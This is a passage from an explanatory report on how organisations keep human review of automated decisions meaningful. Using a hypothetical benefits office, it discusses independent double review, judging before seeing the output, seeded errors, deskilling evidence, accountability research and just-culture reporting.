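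The office could credit reviewers for the time overrides take, or plan the work in hours instead of files. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better than the quota, because it would reward reviewers for changing correct decisions. The checklist's suggested performance indicators include error detection. To use that indicator fairly, the office would have to know how many errors each reviewer had faced. It could, for instance, place seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs, among the real cases.

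### Does careful review use up the savings?

Organisations often automate to save money, and meeting these conditions reduces the saving. If a clerk needs 30 minutes to decide a claim without software, the benefits office needs 36 clerks for 10,000 claims. Automation with ten reviewers saves 26 posts, but with the 24 reviewers needed to read every file properly it saves only 12, and the office must still pay the vendor. If a clerk could decide a claim unaided in 20 minutes, the time a proper review takes, automation would save no posts. A critic might add that the office would do more good by spending the salaries of the 14 extra reviewers on correcting the rule that misreads childcare refunds.

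The EDPS would reply that human oversight cannot make up for a bad system. A system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until the deployer has dealt with the risks. Herrmann agrees that an organisation should replace or reconfigure an AI system if users routinely have to intervene, and warns that permanent suspicion creates unnecessary work and worsens the combined performance of people and system. This answers the objection for plainly unfit systems. It helps the benefits office less, because 96% of its decisions are correct and reviewers still have to read many files to find the wrong ones.

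The saving may also be smaller than it looks. If the office does not pay a reviewer to find a wrong refusal, the claimant loses income and has to do the work of appealing, and the office may have to pay later, as the Australian government did after Robodebt.

The objection still counts against any promise to read every file with care. Targeted review is more realistic for the benefits office, provided the office admits which decisions nobody reads. Cost is a much weaker reason to withhold the other conditions. It costs almost nothing to write the power to override into a job description, provide a page of guidance or set a quota that allows for overrides. But Polish advisers mostly lacked time, which is expensive to provide.

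## How can reviewers keep judging for themselves?

Even when a reviewer has enough time and authority, the software's answer may influence how she reads every file. Organisations have several ways to keep her judgement independent and preserve her ability to judge, but researchers have tested few of them on people doing their ordinary jobs.

| Practice | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|
| Two independent reviewers | Arithmetic, and long use in breast screening |
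| Recording a judgement before seeing the output | Experiments, including one with radiologists |
| Prompts that force a pause | Mostly laboratory tasks |
| Seeded errors | Routine use in airport security, and laboratory tasks |
| Training on past failures | A small laboratory experiment |
| Regular work without the system | Analogy with aviation; field studies of doctors test whether skill declines, but not whether practice prevents it |
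| Rotation | Analogy with airport security |

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer in the benefits office catches 30% of the wrong decisions they review. The first reviewer corrects 120 of the month's 400 wrong decisions and misses 280. A second reviewer who reads the same files without knowing the first one's verdicts catches 30% of those 280, or 84. Together they correct 204, or 51%. But if the second reviewer sees "approved" beside each file and therefore catches only 5% of the remaining errors, the pair corrects 134, or 33.5%. If she always defers to her colleague, the office pays a second salary and still corrects only 120.

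Hiding the verdict does not make two reviewers fully independent, because people with the same training and the same incomplete file tend to miss the same things. If half of the errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 60% of those while nobody catches the other half, each reviewer catches 30% overall. Two reviewers together catch 84% of the easy errors, or 42% of all errors. A second reviewer helps more if she knows something different or phones the claimant.

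The office must also decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table assumes that each reviewer wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions, independently of the other.

| Rule | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 120 | 192 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 204 | 380 |
| Two reviewers, both must want to override | 36 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, and a third person settles every disagreement correctly | 204 | 4 |

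The last rule is clearly the best but also the most expensive. The office would need twice as many reviewers, and the third person would receive about 544 disputed files a month. At 20 minutes each, those files would take 181 hours, more than one full-time reviewer works in a month. It makes more sense to reserve double review for decisions that could do serious harm, such as refusals that leave a household without income. Breast-screening programmes in Europe commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the EU AI Act's rule on face matches follows the same principle.

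A person who checks the software's answer is already the second reader of the file. If she starts from that answer, the same arithmetic applies to her.

### Judging the file before seeing the output

In judgement-first review, the software's decision stays hidden until the reviewer has read the evidence and recorded a provisional decision. If the two match, the decision goes out. If they differ, she rereads the file and writes down a reason for her final decision, whichever way it goes, so that accepting the software's decision is no easier than overruling it.

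*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared this order with the usual one in a radiology experiment. Participants who had to commit to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. People seem to defend an answer once they have written it down. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises other studies in which the method reduced reliance on wrong advice but also led experts to make less use of advice that was more accurate than they were. A deployer should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to look again or ask someone else, since letting the provisional decision stand automatically would raise the false override rate.

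The radiologists took no longer when they judged first, which surprised the researchers. A benefits office should not expect the same. A radiologist has to look at the image either way, but a reviewer who used to ask only whether a refusal seemed plausible would now have to work out the household's income. She would probably need the 20 minutes of a proper review, so the office could have reviewers judge first only on selected files. Reviewers under pressure might also type "refuse" every time and wait for the software's answer. Managers could detect this by comparing provisional decisions with the evidence.

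If the software can read the reviewer's notes, the reviewer's opinion can also influence the software. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns AI systems that discuss diagnoses with doctors and, as its title indicates, a doctor's opinion can mislead the AI as well as help it. Under one set of instructions in the paper, the AI asks whether the doctor wants to share an assessment before it starts its own analysis. If she does, their later agreement is weaker evidence that either of them is right. A deployer that wants two independent opinions should store the reviewer's provisional decision where the model cannot read it.

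*From Evidence to Decision* also explores "evaluative AI", in which the software supplies evidence for and against possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. People then have no recommendation to anchor on, though the software still selects the evidence.

### Prompts that force a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Software might show a recommendation only when the user asks for it, or require the user to say why it could be wrong before accepting it.

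*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than explanations did. But people tended to prefer and trust the designs they performed worse with. The benefit went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard. The task was swapping ingredients in meals, so the result shows only what these steps can do over an hour or so with no job at stake.

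The benefits office could require reviewers to select the payslip that supports the income figure before they can click "confirm". If that took 20 seconds a file, each reviewer would spend about five and a half hours a month on it. The effect may not last, because reviewers may come to pick a payslip as mechanically as they click "confirm". The office could limit this step to refusals and occasionally check whether the selected payslips match the income figures.

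### Errors planted on purpose

Airport security routinely uses seeded errors. In Threat Image Projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, she sees a message that the item was fictional. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message that she missed one. Real bombs are so rare that she would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether she can spot them.

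Laboratory research supports showing people more targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. However, searching an image is much quicker than reading a claim, so the benefit for office work is a plausible guess.

The benefits office could take closed claims in which it has confirmed an error, change the identifying details and add two a day to each reviewer's 50 files. Each reviewer would then see about four wrong files a day instead of two, which would add about 17 minutes, or 4%, to her reading time. Adding these files would help more as the software improved. If the real error rate were 0.4%, a reviewer would see one wrong file a week, and adding just one a day would raise that to six.

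A seeded refusal must never reach a claimant, so the office has to give the file a label the reviewer cannot see, and withdraw the file once she has dealt with it. The seeds also have to resemble real errors, or reviewers will become good at finding the wrong things. If managers discipline staff for missing a seed, staff will probably concentrate on recognising seeds. The office can also use the same files to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, but that is a separate use with its own problems.

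### Training on real failures

In training on past failures, reviewers decide files that the system got wrong and then see what they missed. This gives them practice, which a general warning about automation bias does not. The office already has such files in its overturned refusals. It should mix in plenty of correct decisions, since a course made up only of errors would teach people to distrust everything.

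Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested a version of this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with the help of a diagnostic system. Those who had experienced the system's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had not, but they were still at risk of following wrong advice. The evidence is encouraging but limited, and none of the participants had been doing the job for years. Such training also dates quickly, since a course built around the error in the childcare refund rule prepares reviewers for a problem that disappears once the vendor corrects the rule.

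### Do people lose the skill to judge?

Checking an income calculation takes much the same skill as making one, so a reviewer who could no longer decide a claim without the software would be a poor check on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the Polish study mentioned earlier, is the best-known attempt to measure this loss of skill, called deskilling. It used records from centres where the software, once introduced, switched on or off automatically according to the date. The study excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the software was introduced, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

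The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The rate fell at all four centres, and the association remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than the 22.4% on days without it but lower than the 28.4% in the months before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of such software, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this hard to support without examining each trial's design.

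There are other possible explanations for the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, which freed capacity for people on the waiting list, and the centres performed nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations as before. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou thinks could have had a large effect. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had partly been lucky. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

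A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

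| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling might be real but temporary. For the benefits office, the Polish situation is like a day when the system is down, and the Norwegian one is like going back to manual work for months.

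The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they had never relied on it enough to lose anything. Their rate could also have fallen to about 23%, which is within the margin of error. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

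Other studies are also inconclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years, though the doctors may have improved with experience in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the findings inconsistent. This evidence gives a deployer reason to test how well its reviewers judge without AI, but not to assume that they have lost that skill.

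### Practice without the system

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that practising a task less once a tool does it reliably can be harmless, but becomes unsafe when an organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", in ordinary work or in simulation, and separate audits of how well people perform with and without AI. In their reply to these and other critics, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials.

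Each benefits reviewer could decide eight claims a month from the documents alone, though nobody has established that eight are enough. At 30 minutes a claim, this would take the ten reviewers 40 hours in total, about 3% of their reading time. The office could run the software afterwards and look into any differences before sending the decisions out, so claimants would still get a second check. The office would also find out whether its staff could cope if somebody used stop authority to halt the system.

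Airlines have done this for longer. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert because flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The agency encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, and to cover manual flying in training. US rules also require airline pilots to practise manoeuvres by hand, such as slow flight and instrument approaches. Pilots therefore keep up the skill partly on real flights and partly in simulators, where mistakes endanger no one.

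Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A reviewer's work is entirely that kind of thinking. The comparison is limited, because a pilot without automation must fly the aircraft at once, while a reviewer can usually take another day.

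### Work that people can keep doing well

These practices all require more effort from reviewers, who may not sustain it in a dull job. The simplest remedy is to rotate reviewers between tasks. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from it. A benefits office could have staff alternate between reviewing automated decisions and deciding claims unaided, which would give them both variety and practice. The office would have to train people for both tasks and would lose some time at each switch. There is little direct evidence on rotation among people who review automated decisions.

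In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They then thought of ways to check less, such as concentrating on full marks, zero marks and students who had narrowly failed. One participant who looked for students the AI had marked too harshly enjoyed the work more than others in the group, while another felt bad about taking points away.

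Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's abilities, to contribute something meaningful and to have contact with others. When they designed their own interfaces, two groups left out the accept-or-reject button for each test so that people would not feel obliged to grade every one. This makes the work more bearable but makes reviewers somewhat less independent, because regrading a test is what allows them to disagree with the AI. If reviewers look only where the AI reports low confidence, they will miss its confident mistakes. An office that adopts such a design should also have reviewers check a random sample of the other files. The workshops explored what people wanted but did not establish which approach catches the most errors.

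The same research group then studied oversight as part of people's ordinary work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. Tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive, felt cut off from students and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

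In week nine the researchers changed six things. Tutors could now filter conversations to choose what to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback once to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

Tutors valued the filter and sharing most. One said sharing created "a sense of community". In the questionnaires, all but one rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes. However, all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, perhaps because sharing had made them notice what was missing. They still doubted that their feedback mattered, since they had seen it change the assistant only once. This is rare evidence from a real job over several months, but it comes from eight student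 tutors who had the new features for about three weeks. The researchers also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

Some features that make the work pleasant can weaken reviewers' independence. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, and Faas and colleagues warn that this may make people's judgement depend on the system they are supposed to assess. Discussing cases carries a similar risk if a colleague sees the verdict before forming her own. A benefits office could avoid this by letting reviewers discuss a file only after each has recorded a decision. It could also tell reviewers what an override led to, for instance that the vendor had corrected the childcare refund rule, because the tutors wanted this kind of feedback and did not get it.

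The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation but taken the opposite view in another. Better screens could show reviewers where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in the organisation has to decide what the assistant ought to do and take responsibility for that decision. A benefits office can refer to a statute, but it must still decide what counts as an error, for example whether a refusal is wrong if the claimant sent the payslip a day late.

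## Who should answer for a decision, and how can staff still speak up?

Once the benefits office has decided what counts as an error, it must decide who answers for one. Otherwise, the blame tends to fall on the reviewer, because her name is on the file. The office can prevent this by naming in advance who is responsible. But people who expect blame may hide what they know, so the office has to hold them to account without making them afraid to report a fault.

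### One refusal, four contributions

A woman applies for housing support. She earns 1,900 euros a month, and the income limit is 2,100. She is also reimbursed 300 euros a month for childcare, which the statute does not treat as income. The software counts it anyway, calculates her income as 2,200 euros and proposes a refusal, which a reviewer confirms.

The office's policy team had written that "regular payments" count as income, without thinking of refunds. The vendor's programmers noticed during testing that refunds had their own payment code, but followed the instruction without asking about it. A manager set a target of 50 files a day and approved a screen that showed only total income. The reviewer could have opened the bank statement but did not.

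Any one of them could have prevented this refusal, but some contributed more than others to the wider problem. Suppose the fault causes 60 wrong refusals a month for five months, or 300 in total. The policy team and the vendor contributed to all 300, and the manager made them all harder to catch. A reviewer who handles a tenth of the files confirmed about 30. If the tribunal judges people by their own contributions, as Bovens prefers, most of the responsibility lies with people who never saw the woman's file.

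Before anything goes wrong, an office can write down who answers for an automated decision. This named owner is one person who has to explain how the system works and has the power to change it.

| Who | Answers for | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Head of housing support, as owner of refusals on income grounds | Whether the rule matches the statute | Change the rule and reopen old refusals |
| Contract manager, as owner of the vendor contract | Whether the vendor raises doubts and corrects faults in time | See test results and withhold payment |
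| Head of operations, as owner of the system | Workloads, screens and whether the system should be running | Suspend the system and pay for more reviewers |
| Reviewer | Whether she checked what she had the time and information to check | Override a decision and report a fault |

Each class of decision needs its own owner because one system may refuse claims, reduce payments and pick out suspected fraud, all under different rules. The vendor owes its contractual duties to the office. The woman has no contract with the vendor, so the office has to answer to her and then take the matter up with the vendor.

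Some faults will fit none of these descriptions, such as a change in another agency's income data. The system owner should answer for these until someone else formally takes them on. The office also needs to record handovers, because owners change jobs. Otherwise it may end up like the hypothetical bank in The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?*, where staff say they followed the system and the vendor says its clients choose the settings.

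A senior owner who cannot change the rule or suspend the system is still a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The third column of the table therefore matters at least as much as the second. There is little direct evidence on the effects of naming an owner for an automated system. The closest is the study of 708 American workplaces, in which making particular people responsible for diversity had broader effects than training did.

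### Does accountability make people more careful?

Several experiments have tested whether people check automated advice better when they expect to answer for the result. Early ones used a simulated flight task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

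In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students identifying enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

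Professional pilots responded differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) studied commercial pilots as well as students, and found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. A later analysis of the data showed that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also links feeling accountable to less automation bias. This does not show that the feeling caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, and pilots who noticed that they were doing well may have been readier to say they felt accountable.

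The pilots also tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared when they explained their decisions. This is a problem for any system that relies on explanations given after the fact. A benefits reviewer may sincerely describe a check that she did not make, so it is better for her to note at the time which document she relied on.

In a personnel selection study, telling people that they were responsible for the decision did little to make them check the system's assessments. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had 93 people use a dashboard to choose applicants for two jobs. One group received general information about the system, one also learned that it could make errors, and one learned that the decision was their responsibility. The last group felt more responsible, but they did not check the dashboard's assessments significantly more than the group with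 general information.

The warning about errors led to more checking, on at least some measures. In the first task, people who received it opened about 15 pages of detail on average, compared with 8 in the group given general information. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. All the groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 correct choices out of 5, so there was little room for improvement. Across all participants, though, those who checked more tended to choose better.

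### Answering for results or for method

These experiments were short, with the main exception of a forecasting tournament that ran for ten months from August 2014, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). Its 1,850 participants, most of them highly educated Americans, estimated the probability of political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their answer to each until that question closed.

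The researchers gave all the forecasters the same training and randomly assigned them to three kinds of accountability. Under outcome accountability, forecasters answered only for their accuracy. Under process accountability, they answered for how they reached their forecasts. Half of their score depended on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half depended on how useful trained raters found their written reasons. A hybrid group answered equally for accuracy and process.

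The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings of their written reasons that led the reader to change a forecast |
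|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and method | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Forecasters who answered only for outcomes were the most accurate, and their lead over those who answered only for process grew with time. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer only for process stay close to the approved guidelines, while people who answer for outcomes experiment and learn. But forecasters who answered for process gave more persuasive explanations, and when readers did change a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time. Individually, forecasters who answered for both were about as accurate as those who answered only for outcomes.

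A separate comparison suggests that either kind of accountability is better than none, since forecasters without it scored 0.411. This result is weaker because those forecasters were recruited differently and received no feedback, and the lack of feedback may explain much of the gap. Lack of training probably doesn't explain it, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones.

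### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that the experiments used "accountability" to mean different things. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being prepared to explain oneself to somebody. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum that can question people. In their hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues gave people a responsibility. Most organisations do the same when they add the line "you remain responsible for the final decision" to a screen.

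The pilots may already have expected scrutiny before the simulator session. Commercial pilots answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so one more interview afterwards adds little. Students expect less scrutiny to begin with, and benefits reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. More scrutiny is unlikely to help much in an office where staff already worry about every decision.

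It also matters whether people know what answer is wanted by those they answer to. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises the psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument that when people know this, they find it easiest to adopt a position those people will accept. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Those who were accountable and had heard that the supervisor took a negative view gave harsher and less accurate ratings than those who were not accountable or had not heard the supervisor's view. Closer supervision could likewise make a reviewer less accurate if she knows her manager wants fewer overrides.

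Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the views of those they must answer to. He adds that in earlier studies of automation the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game unsupervised, and 20 of them expected an interview afterwards. Those 20 played differently from the others, but did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. How long such effects last is unknown.

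Outcome accountability worked in the tournament partly because every question had a clear answer, which forecasters soon learned. A benefits reviewer seldom learns whether she was right. If the office judged her by how many of her decisions were overturned on appeal, it would mostly count wrongful refusals, since people who receive too much rarely appeal, and she could improve her record by approving doubtful claims.

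The office could instead tell reviewers that each month it will pick five of each person's files at random, from both confirmations and overrides, and ask them to explain their decisions. The person asking should be outside the reviewer's line of management and should not reveal a view of the case beforehand. At 20 minutes a file, the 50 files would take about 17 hours a month. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases, a reviewer's five files would include one of its errors only about once every five months. Five files are therefore enough to discuss a reviewer's method but too few to rank her results. Results are a fairer test of the system's owner, who answers for all 10,000 decisions.

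### When the system provides cover

A recommendation also changes how much blame people can expect. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a proposed refusal is wrong. If she confirms it and it is wrong, she shares the blame with the software and receives 1 unit of it. If she overrides it and the software was right, she takes all the blame, which is 3 units. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units for confirming and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units for overriding, so she is safer confirming a decision she thinks is probably wrong. On these numbers, overriding lowers her expected blame only when she is more than 75% sure that the refusal is wrong. If both mistakes brought her equal blame, the threshold would be 50%.

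The best evidence that cover matters outside the laboratory comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already had access to an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate, without changing how the algorithm calculated risk.

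Albright compared these cases with high-risk ones, which received no such recommendation, before and after the change. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this rise could have come from the predictions, since the new policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the predictions in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges could have learned almost nothing new about them from the score.

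Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits another crime, because whoever designed the recommendation shares it. Albright calls this "reputational cover" in the 2024 version of the paper. The data fit this explanation but do not show the judges' motives. Some may have followed the recommendation because they regarded it as state policy, whether or not it protected them from blame.

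According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing a competitive re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny seems to have made the judges follow the algorithm more without making their decisions noticeably more effective.

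People can also use a system's output as cover when it suits them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, describes judges who selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions. A signed decision that cites a score may thus reflect the official's own preference. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that software can more subtly weaken people's sense of responsibility.

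In Kentucky, cover from blame probably helped some people get out of jail. A deployer can give similar cover to reviewers who disagree with the system by writing guidance on when to override it. A reviewer who follows the guidance and turns out to be wrong can point to it. A mistaken override then brings less blame, closer to that for a mistaken confirmation.

### Reporting a fault that you helped to cause

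A reviewer can override one refusal more easily than she can report that the software has been counting childcare refunds as income for months. She has probably confirmed about 30 of the resulting refusals herself. If the office punishes errors, she has a good reason to correct the file in front of her and say nothing about the others.

Psychological safety means that people feel able to ask questions and raise concerns at work. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* links a lack of it to fear of blame and under-reporting. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that better-led hospital teams had more recorded drug errors, not fewer as she had expected, probably because their members were more willing to report them. A benefits office that rewards teams for low numbers of reported faults may therefore be rewarding staff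 for not speaking up.

Aviation has a well-known system for getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares what it learns.

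NASA cannot discipline pilots, so reporting to it is safer than reporting to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The regulator does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person has had no other in the past five years. It can still record that the violation took place.

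A benefits office could let reviewers send reports to someone outside operations, such as an internal auditor, who would keep their names from their manager. In a team of ten, the manager may still guess who sent a report. Agencies that use the same vendor could share a reporting system, which would protect names better and, as in aviation, pass warnings between organisations.

### Honest error and recklessness

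Many hospitals and airlines aim for a "just culture", in which staff can report honest errors without punishment but know which behaviour is unacceptable. *Ethical Issues of Risk Management Disclosure in Healthcare Networks* separates intentional acts, recklessness and unforeseen circumstances. In *Grounded accountability in life-and-death high-consequence healthcare settings*, hospital managers and board members say they do not punish staff for decisions that match their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. One team used this approach to review a case in which a patient received an intravenous drug they were allergic to.

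In the benefits office, a reviewer who reads the file and misses the refund has made an honest error, while one who refuses claimants because she dislikes their names has acted deliberately. A reviewer who confirms 50 files a day without opening any of them looks reckless, but the target may leave too little time to read them. To judge such cases, the office can use the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised, and ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that position. If all ten reviewers confirm files without opening them, the office should question the person who set the target.

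Organisations can turn this distinction into another way of punishing people. *Restorative Just Culture* criticises the "algorithms" that some healthcare leaders use to decide who is culpable, which typically end in warnings or suspensions, and recommends a restorative approach. *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* explains that this means repairing the damage from an incident and restoring the well-being of those involved. It also cites researchers who argue that punishment makes it harder to learn from mistakes.

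A just culture policy does not by itself remove staff's fear of speaking up. Britain's National Health Service has tried "no-blame", "fair blame" and "open and fair" cultures. Yet *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* cites a staff survey in which 25.1% of respondents did not feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* also found that blame persists in some healthcare settings. It cites research in which hospitals with a better safety culture had fewer harmful incidents, but having more money or staff might improve both.

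Doubt, as well as fear, can keep people quiet. *From blame to learning*, a study of nurses, notes that staff often doubt that a report will lead to any real improvement. The office can address this doubt more easily than the fear. It could promise that a named person will reply within ten working days, saying what the owner will change or why nothing will change. Such a reply would also have helped the Australian officials who took silence from their superiors as acceptance.

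### From a report to its causes

A root-cause review starts from an incident and keeps asking what made it possible. For the woman's refusal, it might go as follows:

- The software counted the refund because the specification did not mention refunds.
- The vendor's programmers did not ask about the separate payment code for refunds because the contract did not require them to raise such doubts.
- The reviewer missed it because her screen showed only the total.
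- The fault lasted for five months because staff who handled successful appeals corrected the individual files but did not tell the policy team.

Each answer leads to a change that one of the named owners can make. The head of housing support can correct the specification and search for the other 299 refusals. The contract manager can require the vendor to ask about any payment code the specification does not cover. The head of operations can change the screen and make sure appeal results reach the policy team. Each change needs a deadline, and someone other than the owner should check that it has been made.

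The name "root cause" is slightly misleading, because there are four causes here and correcting any one of them would have reduced the harm. Reviews can stop too early. If the office concludes that the reviewer should have opened the bank statement and sends her on a course, the next reviewer will see the same screen. Reviews can also go too far back and end in "culture" or "lack of resources", which nobody in the office can correct quickly.

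The people who run the review should not be responsible for anything it might criticise. The head of operations, for example, would find it easier to identify a careless reviewer than an unrealistic target. The reviewer should take part because she knows how people actually work through 50 files.

### What Australian agencies told their staff

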